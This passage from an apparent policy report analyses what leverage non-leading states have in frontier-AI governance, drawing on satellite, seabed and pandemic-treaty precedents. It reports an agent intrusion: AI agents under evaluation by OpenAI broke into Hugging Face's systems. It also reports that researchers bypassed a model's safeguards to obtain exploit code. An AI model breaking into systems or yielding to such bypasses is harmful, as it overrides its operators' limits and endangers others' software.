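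The ninth round ended on 13 November without agreement. Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), and governments plan further rounds in January, February and March. They still aim to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

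The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, left WHO in January 2026. It has also sought pathogen samples from African governments through separate health-aid agreements. Each agreement gives American companies another possible source of samples and makes the common system easier to avoid.

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group on access to medicines, thinks the approach relies on the wrong kind of leverage. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that users can get pathogens elsewhere, that tracing who used which sequence may be impractical, and that restricting information impedes the science needed for vaccines. Love would instead impose the obligations when governments authorise and buy products, because they have more leverage over manufacturers then.

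This would avoid the health-security objection, but it would shift leverage to states with large markets. A company would concede a lot to sell in the EU, while a small, poor country that refused to authorise a vaccine would mainly deprive its own people. Developing countries would therefore need large markets such as Brazil and India to impose the same conditions together, or rich governments to impose them on their own companies.

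### What each kind of leverage required

| Leverage | What it required | What it cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dated renegotiation | A date in the first agreement, and an owner that still needed its partners when the date came | More than eight years under the old terms, and capital spent mostly on American equipment | The old terms continued until members agreed on new ones |
| Another supplier | Rich governments willing to pool money, and an aerospace industry | A failed rocket programme, and higher launch prices | It took too long to help in the talks then under way |
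| An input that only outsiders hold | Samples that companies needed soon and could not easily get elsewhere | Poorer disease surveillance, including in Indonesia | Other samples or genetic data can replace it |

A renegotiation on a set date is the easiest of these to obtain, because the owner gives up nothing when it signs. A negotiator should try to add a consequence for missing the date, such as an automatic cap on the owner's votes. Letting the whole agreement expire would be riskier, since Intelsat's smaller members, like Comsat, would have lost their telephone links. The owner's partners should expect little from the talks if they have become less important to it by then.

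A state whose leverage comes from an input it controls should get signed contracts while that input is scarce. Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples would have been worth much less if the rules had still been under discussion when companies learned to work from genetic sequences. The warning signs are easy to spot: the technology's owner builds a stockpile, signs separate agreements with other holders of the input, or pays for research into a substitute.

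## What AI developers and their governments need from other states

Intelsat's American owners needed foreign telephone networks, and vaccine makers needed Indonesian virus samples. AI developers depend on a few foreign companies for the machines and components needed to make their chips, but they need nothing so specific from most of the countries where people use their models. The developers' governments also want partners for other reasons, and many of those partners want reliable access to the best models in return. They learned in June 2026 that this access was unreliable.

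### The June 2026 cutoff

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company held it back from general release until it had better safeguards. On 2 June *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would join the programme. They included power, water and health-care organisations, and maintainers of software that governments and companies around the world rely on.

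TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the Financial Times's list of 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only developing country among them.

Ten days later the US government stepped in. The dates come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

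- 9 June: Anthropic releases two versions of a new model. Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, goes to the public. Mythos 5, which has fewer, goes to a small number of Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: At 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic receives an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. To comply, it disables both models for everyone.
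- 26 June: The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: The government lifts the controls.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns worldwide. Anthropic is still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

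*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same month, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The government later dropped that restriction too.

### What the cutoff showed about dependence

The order treated allies like everyone else. A Canadian water company lost Fable 5 on the same terms as a user in a hostile state, and when the US government began to ease the order, American organisations regained access first. Anthropic attributes the reversal to its work with the government and Amazon. There is no sign that pressure from a foreign government contributed to it.

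The damage was limited because Anthropic's older models stayed available. Taken literally, the company's statement means foreign partners could also keep using Mythos Preview, the version it had offered them on 2 June. A country whose hospitals or power grid depended on the newest model would have suffered much more during those 18 days.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. On this account, the US government panicked over a reported flaw and used export controls because it had no other tool. If it wanted to coerce allies, it could do so without ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services. This is a good argument about motive, but it offers little reassurance to customers who depend on these services, since they lose access whether Washington is hostile or merely alarmed.

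The next cutoff may also harm the United States less. American customers lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell who was foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, says that companies now need to consider controls to check their users' nationality. With such controls, a developer could shut out foreigners and keep serving Americans. It would still lose its foreign revenue, but the government would no longer face angry customers at home.

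### The inventory

The table lists what other states could withhold at the end of 2026. The replacement times are rough judgements, because nobody has yet had to replace most of these inputs quickly.

| Input | Main holders | Time to replace | What withholding costs the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines and their optics | The Netherlands and Germany | Probably a decade for the most advanced | A leading export industry, and likely retaliation |
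| Manufacture of advanced chips | Taiwan | Several years, and only in part | Its main industry, and American military support |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | A few years, since one large supplier is American | Chip exports, and customers who may not return |
| Wafers and chemicals | Japan | Months to years, depending on the material | Sales, and customers who may not return |
| Critical minerals | China for refining, many states for ore | Years for a new mine or refinery, less with a stockpile | Export revenue |
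| Data-centre sites and power | Gulf states, Nordic countries, Canada and others | Short before construction, long afterwards | Investment, and a local supply of computing power |
| Markets and regulatory approval | The European Union, Japan, India, Brazil | No quick substitute for a large market | Its own users lose the product |
| Talent | India, European states, Canada and others | Slow | Restrictions on its own citizens |
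| Security testing and verification | Britain and other allies | Short for testing, with no substitute for inspection on a state's own territory | Less warning of threats to itself |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it depends on the German company Zeiss for the optics. No other input on the list would be harder to replace. But chipmakers could keep using the machines they have, at least until they needed parts and servicing, so an embargo would take months or years to slow the supply of AI chips. It would also hit Taiwan and South Korea, where ASML has its largest customers for these machines, before it reached its intended targets, the American developers who buy the chips.

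The Dutch have little left to withhold from China, the other leading state. They have never licensed the export of ASML's most advanced machines there, largely because the United States asked them not to. The Dutch bore part of the commercial loss, and the United States got the main strategic benefit.

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that supplies data to AI processors. The third large supplier, Micron, is American and would gain if South Korea refused to sell. Alarming customers can also lead them to develop other sources. After Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, South Korean factories kept running, and their owners and government paid to develop alternatives.

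China has shown that withholding minerals can work. It used its near-monopolies to retaliate during the tariff war with the United States (Stanciuc, *Pax Silica*, 2026). But China is a leading state with a refining industry, whereas most other countries with minerals export ore or concentrate. Kazakhstan has significant reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, but it couldn't do much harm by stopping its exports. It can still bargain because Washington wants a source outside China.

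A site for a data centre resembles the military bases and satellite ground stations of earlier decades. A developer can compare offers until it builds, but after that it has billions invested in one place. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, published by the research group Forethought, suggests that states should host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. The developer would gain too, because computing power abroad would give it more leverage with its own government. But the chips wear out or fall behind within a few years, and replacing American ones may require an American licence. A developer's guarantee wouldn't have helped in June either, since Anthropic had to obey the order, so the host would need the guarantee to come from the developer's government.

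Large markets have already changed how American technology companies behave, as Brookings acknowledges in the case of Europe. A government with a large market can credibly refuse to admit a model until the developer meets a safety condition, but it can hardly win guaranteed access by threatening to do without the model. Forethought argues that wide adoption protects a country because developers would lose more revenue by cutting it off. But wide adoption also means that the country would lose more from being cut off, and probably sooner than the developers would.

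States can do little with talent except compete for it. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so American developers evidently rely on people from other countries, but a democratic government has few acceptable ways to stop its researchers from leaving. It can offer them work at home, and that offer becomes more attractive if the American government bars foreigners from using their own employer's models.

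Britain's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Such testing is useful, but American agencies and private firms can do much of it. The United States has a stronger need for foreign help in fixing software, because American companies run code that foreigners maintain. It is therefore safer if those maintainers have good tools. Foreign partners could point this out when they ask for Mythos 5, though carrying out a threat to leave flaws unrepaired would endanger them too.

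Verification would matter only if the United States and China were seriously considering limits on AI. They would then need to know about large data centres in third countries, and those countries would have to report the centres or admit inspectors. Until then, there is no demand for other states' help with verification.

### The danger of retaliation

Most holders of a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with very few suppliers, also depend on American chips, cloud services or military protection. According to Brookings, if a group of states tried to become more independent, Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced processors, tighten the rules on how cloud customers use them, impose trade measures on semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, or use security ties to discourage governments from taking part. American rules also cover some equipment made abroad with American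 technology. ASML is exposed to these rules because its most advanced machines contain a light source from its subsidiary in California.

In the even-split model used earlier for satellites, expected retaliation can erase what a holder gains by threatening to withhold an input. Suppose the leading state would lose 30 and the holder 10 if the holder withheld the input. The threat improves the holder's share by (30 − 10)/2 = 10. If both sides expect retaliation that would add 25 to the holder's loss and 5 to the leading state's, the improvement is (35 − 35)/2 = 0.

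Timing adds to the holder's disadvantage. Anthropic switched off its models on the day it received the order, while a halt in lithography exports would affect chipmakers only gradually. A government that started such a contest would therefore suffer first, and its voters might lose patience before the other side felt any effect.

Brookings concludes that Europe, Japan and South Korea shouldn't use their positions to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It recommends that they make mutual dependence more visible and better organised, and prepare for pressure with stockpiles, several suppliers and software that can move between cloud providers. This is sensible advice about public threats, but following it wouldn't remove the leverage, because American officials can work out for themselves how much harm a Dutch or Korean refusal would do. The preparations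 matter more than the tone, because each one reduces the damage that retaliation can do.

### When chokepoints matter most

The value of an input also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

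| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies develop systems that others can't easily copy. The companies learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The United States can then restrict the best models, and has a reason to, because they have serious military and cyber uses. Allies might get some access for their government agencies, while the public gets much less.

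Chokepoints matter most when the gap between the best AI models and the rest is large. A country without the best models is then badly off and has no good substitute, so it needs something that makes the US government reluctant to cut it off. If the gap is small, a country that loses access to an American model can switch to one nearly as good. Using AI well is then the harder task, especially if progress is fast and the country's companies and ministries have little time to adjust.

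Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that finding a chokepoint is worthwhile in almost every scenario. They add that governments can't wait to see which scenario occurs, because these positions take so long to build. Taiwan's strength in chips, for example, goes back to investments in the early 1980s. The argument is stronger for countries that already have a promising industry than for those that would have to start one, since most attempts to create a new ASML would presumably fail.

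### How large the gap is now

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind the best American models. Reiners says Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi perform comparably to their American counterparts. Brookings thinks such cheap alternatives weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

In the June episode, Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. But the flaws were fairly simple, so they were within reach of much weaker models. At the end of June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The gap between models is therefore wider for the most dangerous abilities, which are the ones a government is most likely to restrict.

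The gap between the leading AI developers and others may not stay wide for long in any one area. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The leading developers will have better models by then.

The same lag in months also leaves a larger gap in ability when the frontier moves faster. If the frontier improves by *g* each month and open models follow *L* months behind, the gap is about *g* × *L*. If progress became twice as fast, the gap would double even if open models stayed exactly six months behind. Carnegie's two variables are therefore linked, as its researchers acknowledge, and a government that tracks only the lag may miss a move towards Chokepoint World.

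At the end of 2026, progress is fast and the gap is moderate for most purposes. Most countries can manage with open models if they have to, but not those that need the strongest cyber tools. Chinese developers also choose to give these models away, and could stop with their next release.

### Adopting American systems and trading for access

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments, because they have working industries and bureaucracies to transform and don't have to spend their money on building models, a race they were never going to win.

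There is a good economic case for access to frontier models. Forethought points out that most of what AI needs to be useful, such as factories, workers and customers, is outside the United States. If other countries have access to the models, much of the gain should go to them. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, warns that a country using second-rate AI may fall behind in growth, science and strategic strength, which is also a reason not to rely only on cheap alternatives.

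The strategy fails if middle powers lose access to frontier AI. Forethought argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China, so they should help and secure continued access in return. In the same essay, Forethought concedes that securing access is hard, and asks what Britain could realistically do if the United States refused. Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, accepts that economic ties are enough only while AI is mainly a civilian technology, and that middle powers also need strategic leverage once it matters for defence.

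A negotiator who chooses this route should secure commitments from the American government as well as the developer before the country becomes dependent. The bargain is going badly if the country keeps supplying what it promised but receives only assurances of goodwill in return.

### Pooling capacity

No middle power can match the United States or China on its own, so Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs, computing centres and testing, but keep control of applications at home. The plan concentrates on robotics and industrial AI, where American companies are less dominant and the three have a lot of useful factory data. A technique called federated training lets them improve a shared model without moving that data out of the factory.

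The scheme would depend on public purchasing. Each government would make binding commitments to buy from suppliers across the group. The suppliers could borrow against the expected revenue, and would learn from operating their systems in hospitals, ports and power grids. China is already far ahead on volume, accounting for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings recommends that the group avoid competing on price and sell to buyers who won't accept a Chinese controller however cheap it is.

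*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* makes a more ambitious proposal, that "bridge powers" carry out the first, most expensive stage of training together and then bet on research directions that don't depend on matching American scale. The aim would be to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. Leicht now supports joint frontier models too, or at least gives them more weight than he used to. In an interview with Reed in June 2026, he put the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026.

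The group would still buy American chips. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and is building models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Funding is another problem, since Brookings estimates that its own, narrower plan would cost several hundred billion dollars and admits that existing European and national schemes can plausibly supply only tens of billions. Changes to the EU budget also need unanimity.

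The G77 could at least agree on a text before its members had to pay for anything. Members of this coalition have to pay first, and each government will want the computing centre on its own soil. If they announce national projects under a common label but never buy from each other, they will be a coalition in name only.

### Building sovereign AI

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, defines "sovereign AI" as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. This is a more modest goal than self-sufficiency. The paper offers four routes to it: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using systems from several places.

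The best argument for some domestic capability is that it gives a state a better fallback. A model a year behind the frontier can still keep a tax office running if an American company has to withdraw its service. South Korea has gone furthest among the middle powers, through a national competition between groups of companies. Four Korean models from the first half of 2026 are on Epoch AI's list of notable models, although none equals the best American or Chinese systems.

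Open-weight models provide much the same insurance for far less money if the country has its own computing power and people who can adapt and secure them. For most states, using these models is a better use of a small budget than training one from scratch. The case for a national model is stronger when foreign developers serve the country's languages badly, or when the work is too sensitive for a model whose training nobody in the country has seen.

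Alignment is the quickest of the four routes. The United Arab Emirates has invested in the American AI industry and is getting a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. Chatham House considers alignment rational for states with acute security threats or little technical capacity, but warns that a junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. The junior partner may also have to adopt standards it dislikes.

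### Staying between the blocs

A state that buys from both superpowers can play them off against each other without having to guess which will win. Neither superpower has settled what winning would mean, according to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*. A country that aligns early may therefore end up supporting a different goal from the one it expected.

Competition between suppliers affects American policy. Reiners notes that the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia chips for China in 2025 because officials feared that buyers would turn to Huawei. A country with a usable Chinese alternative can hope for similar but smaller concessions.

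Singapore is the usual model of neutrality between the United States and China, and hosts research centres from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. The Atlas Institute (2025) cautions that Singapore's wealth, efficiency and position are exceptional. Neutrality is also easiest while neither power demands that other states choose a side, and in August 2026 the United States appeared ready to demand it.

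### Pax Silica and its Chinese rival

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative from 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and AI models. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the European Union. It is not legally binding. Members get access to shared investment projects, and the United States encourages them to coordinate their export controls. A wider group of 35 has signed the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, which does little more than express a common purpose.

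China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined after signing up to Pax Silica in June, and was the only country known to have done both.

In August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35. According to Stanciuc, the draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and called signing the Pax Silica declaration a commitment. According to Brookings, the draft also ruled out simultaneous membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish whether or when Washington would send it.

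Brookings points out that because the draft never named China, its wording could also cover a scheme run by Japan, South Korea and Europe with no Chinese involvement. If Washington reads it that way, the letter would threaten the pooling strategy as much as it threatens neutrality.

It also suggests that the United States cares who joins, because Washington would have no reason to draft an ultimatum if it could do equally well without Kazakhstan. States that have signed neither declaration are in the best position to use this, since they can still ask for something in exchange for signing. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers the American opportunity to shape the spread of AI narrow and probably shrinking, so Washington has some reason to settle early.

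The European Union gave away part of that advantage when it joined Pax Silica in late June, after France dropped its objections. Reiners reports that France had received informal guarantees that the EU wouldn't have to copy American export controls, for instance on ASML's machines. The EU therefore kept some freedom over its most valuable chokepoint. But when its senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign, his first request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, which he did not get. He asked within weeks of the cutoff, when the United States already knew that Europe was going to join.

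## Which strategies and institutional designs could work for frontier AI

The tools that worked for satellites and the seabed may not work for AI if the conditions that made them effective are missing. For example, a vote at the ITU mattered because interference could disrupt everyone's satellites. Negotiators should therefore check whether the condition each tool depended on also exists for AI.

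| Strategy | What made it work before | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Early principles | Leading states did not know who would win, and had little invested | Partly for future systems, not for today's models |
| Forum choice | Leading states needed the forum's decisions | Rarely |
| Issue linkage | Leading states could get their half only through the package | Only for supplies they must keep buying |
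| Withholding an input | The input was scarce and hard to replace | For a few chip suppliers, which risk retaliation |
| Neutral checking | Rivals needed a result that neither would trust from the other | Not until they agree on a limit to check |

### Whether it is still early

It is late for states without frontier AI to seek leverage over today's models, because companies have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars and the United States and China are clearly in the lead. It is earlier for superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task), which nobody has built and which neither country can be sure of building first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if governments start on them before AI begins to accelerate research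 dramatically.

That uncertainty could disappear quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that what states want from an agreement may depend heavily on how far the leading state is ahead of the next one.

A useful early text would bar states from using superintelligence to coerce others and include an interim rule, such as a duty to notify other governments before a very large training run. The 1970 seabed Declaration lacked this kind of rule. The effort is most likely to fail by states adopting a text without one. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes states' international commitments on AI so far as soft law, which does not bind them. An early sign of failure would be a leading state supporting the text and then telling its developers that they don't need to do anything new.

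A shock can make governments more ambitious. One of the 43 works that Hatz reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have looked naive, including one to hand all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. That plan failed, but a state with a draft ready could at least use such a period to put it forward. Waiting for a shock is risky, though. In July, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that evidence about AI may become clear only when it is too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

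### The UN, the summits and small coalitions

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. ITU says the Dialogue's mandate is to exchange practices and build common approaches. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting, where participants called for an inclusive system of global governance. Non-leading states can use the Dialogue to find supporters, but it doesn't require developers to change anything. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

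The scientific panel may prove more useful. In September, its 40 independent experts published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shared facts helped in the seabed talks, where any delegation could test its proposal on the MIT model. States lack a similar set of shared facts about frontier AI, because developers own most of the evidence about what their models can do.

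Many governments would also struggle to use the evidence if they had it. Song Haitao, a member of the panel, told the Dialogue that developing countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel will lose authority unless it balances scientific independence with political legitimacy. It would be a bad sign if the panel's briefs came to rely entirely on what companies choose to publish.

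The separate series of AI summits has done more to create institutions. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration at the first, in Britain in November 2023. By the second, in May 2024, eleven countries and the EU had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). The weakness of smaller forums is that somebody chooses who attends. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the G7's discussions in 2026, but another host might not invite them. None of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty was African.

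Members of a small coalition could start by passing the same rules at home. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. This strategy needs a market large enough that developers would rather comply than leave.

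Even then, developers might comply only on paper. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and just give Europe more documentation. But another researcher points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would be expensive. The coalition should therefore check whether developers change how they train and test models, because extra documentation is weak evidence that they have.

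### Linking issues

States without frontier AI might jointly offer chip equipment, sites for data centres and access to large markets. In return, they would ask for guaranteed access to models and a say in safety testing. But the United States can get most of what they would offer by dealing with one country at a time, as it has been doing through Pax Silica.

The link would hold better if it covered something the leading state has to keep buying. Each generation of AI chips needs new memory, for example, just as each satellite network needs a new ITU registration. A member that signs its own supply deal while the group is still negotiating puts the package at risk.

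A threat to withhold the same supplies would invite retaliation, and would probably lose most of its force once American chipmakers had stockpiled parts.

### Acting as a trusted verifier

A technically capable state with ties to both the United States and China could gain influence by checking AI developers and systems that neither country will let the other inspect. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) bases this argument on how little anyone understands AI models. Even a person with full access to a model's weights may be unable to tell why it gave a particular answer, so trust depends on institutions that audit developers, certify systems and keep records. If the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims, a third state that both trust could do some of this work.

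Tran calls these countries "technological swing states" and describes three strategies:

- South Korea delays and hedges. In 2024 more than half of its chip exports went to China, while it remained a close American ally. When Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories.
- Singapore aligns selectively, choosing different partners for different subjects. It published a governance framework for AI in 2019, and uses audits and certification to connect international standards with South-East Asian rules.
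- India works on the norms themselves. When it hosted the G20 in 2023, it shifted the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

South Korea's result is the most concrete, because the waivers changed American conduct and protected its companies' income. It was also fragile, since the Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might revoke the waivers. Singapore persuaded industry groups to adopt its framework, while India's gain is mainly in wording.

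None of the three has inspected anything on behalf of both the United States and China. The cases show that countries between the two can win concessions and shape standards, but not that both powers would accept them as verifiers. Tran describes the study as an initial exploration and does not claim a full causal theory.

The nearest precedent for a body that verifies limits on AI is the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, which calculates radio interference for governments that may distrust each other. Those governments accept its role because they want their own frequencies registered. The United States and China have no comparable reason to accept an AI verifier, since they have not agreed on any limit for it to check.

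A country that wants to serve as a third-party inspector between rivals can still train inspectors, publish its testing methods and stay out of exclusive blocs. South Korea has joined Pax Silica, which may make it less acceptable to China as an inspector. The strategy would fail if the rivals chose to inspect each other directly, and the first sign of that might be a bilateral exchange of technical staff.

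### How the institutional designs could fail

| Design | AI version | Likely failure | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved share | Computing power or model access set aside for states without developers | The share becomes obsolete | The reserved chips or models are a generation old |
| Joint developer | A multinational company with the sole right to train frontier models | Its largest member takes control once it succeeds | That member asks for exemptions, or moves computing power home |
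| Benefit-sharing fund | A levy on AI revenue, paid out to other states | Nobody has a duty to pay | Governments make pledges but no regular payments |
| Chamber voting | Chambers for leading states, chip suppliers, large markets and other states | The leading states settle matters between themselves | Proposals arrive with their terms already fixed |
| Dated renegotiation | Interim terms that governments must revise | The other members no longer matter by then | The leading state develops substitutes for what they supply |

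### A reserved share of computing power

Suppose an agreement gives non-leading states a pool of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations a year when the largest training run uses 10<sup>27</sup>. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year.

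If the pool's users have the latest algorithms, the pool becomes three times as effective each year. The frontier gains from both trends, so it moves by a factor of 4.5 × 3 = 13.5. After *t* years, the best model that the pool can train is behind the frontier by:

*t* − (*t* ln 3 − ln 10) / ln 13.5 ≈ 0.88 + 0.58*t* years

| Years after the agreement | Largest training run (operations) | Pool as a share of it | Pool's lag behind the frontier |
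|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 10% | 0.9 years |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.2% | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 0.11% | 2.6 years |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 0.005% | 3.8 years |

After about two years, the pool could train a model as good as the best one available when governments signed the agreement. Such a model might be good enough for a tax office or a hospital, but not for defending against the newest cyberattacks. If developers kept their new algorithms secret, the lag would grow by a year every year.

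The growth rates rest partly on informal estimates, and spending cannot rise this fast indefinitely. But any fixed quantity will fall further behind as long as the frontier advances, so a negotiator should ask for a percentage of current capacity, on the same generation of chips that the developer uses. A pool that stayed at 10 per cent of the largest run would remain about eleven months behind, given the same algorithms. Members would also need figures published each year, like those that showed how far Uganda's broadcasting share had deteriorated.

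Guaranteed access to models avoids the problem if it covers each new release. A developer could still keep its best model for internal use, so the guarantee should limit how long it can withhold a model. The June 2026 cutoff showed that the developer's government has to give the guarantee too.

Both versions lack an advantage of the orbit plans, in which governments in 1977 divided positions that nobody owned or was using for television. Computing power belongs to companies that will expect something in return. Countries with good sites for data centres can offer those, but most others would need the support of a larger group.

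### A joint developer on the Intelsat pattern

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests the satellite consortium as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant intellectual tasks. But leverage explains Intelsat's later terms better than its creation. According to the paper, the United States committed itself to a shared system before other countries had put much pressure on it, because it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space and influence in developing countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but realised that they lacked the technology.

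Competition with China could give Washington a similar motive for sharing AI. Forethought also argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. But American companies can already buy the allies' chips and equipment without the allies getting votes in return.

A later research note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), contains a draft treaty and describes itself as work in progress. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would stop training frontier models outside it. The equity would be divided as follows:

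- 52 per cent for the United States
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together
- 10 per cent for countries "in good standing", which agree not to train frontier models
- 23 per cent for sale to other countries and to companies, although companies would have no vote

The United States could decide most matters alone. Forethought explains elsewhere that the idea is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so four of the nine founders could block any of these.

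Countries in good standing would get a fairly good bargain, since most of them could not train a frontier model anyway. Half of their 10 per cent would be split equally and half by population. If the project paid out $1 trillion and 180 countries with a combined 7.5 billion people qualified, a country of 10 million would receive about $278 million from the equal share and $67 million from the population share.

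The founders' main risk is that the United States takes over the project once AGI has been built. To prevent this, the note proposes placing half of the data centres abroad, giving every founder's leaders access to a kill switch, and encrypting the model's weights so that nobody can unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. The foreign data centres are probably the best protection, because the United States could disable a switch on its own territory more easily than it could seize a building in Japan.

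The draft's renegotiation date is a weakness. Permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's partners still controlled their telephone networks when they renegotiated, but the other founders of an AGI project may have little left to offer once it succeeds. It would be safer to renegotiate whenever the largest training run has grown tenfold, which would happen about every 18 months at a growth rate of 4.5 times a year. If the talks failed, the largest member's voting share could fall automatically.

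### Funds and voting chambers

Unlike the proposed seabed fund, an AI fund could draw on an industry that already has revenue, but no one is obliged to pay into it. Vaccine makers contribute to WHO's influenza scheme because they want virus samples, so an AI fund would also need to offer companies something in return. Alternatively, governments could each tax AI sales in their own markets and pool part of the money, but the countries with the largest markets would have to agree to share their revenue.

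Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict chip supplies to states that stay out. This would give outsiders a reason to join. Critics say such clubs can widen the gap between members and other states.

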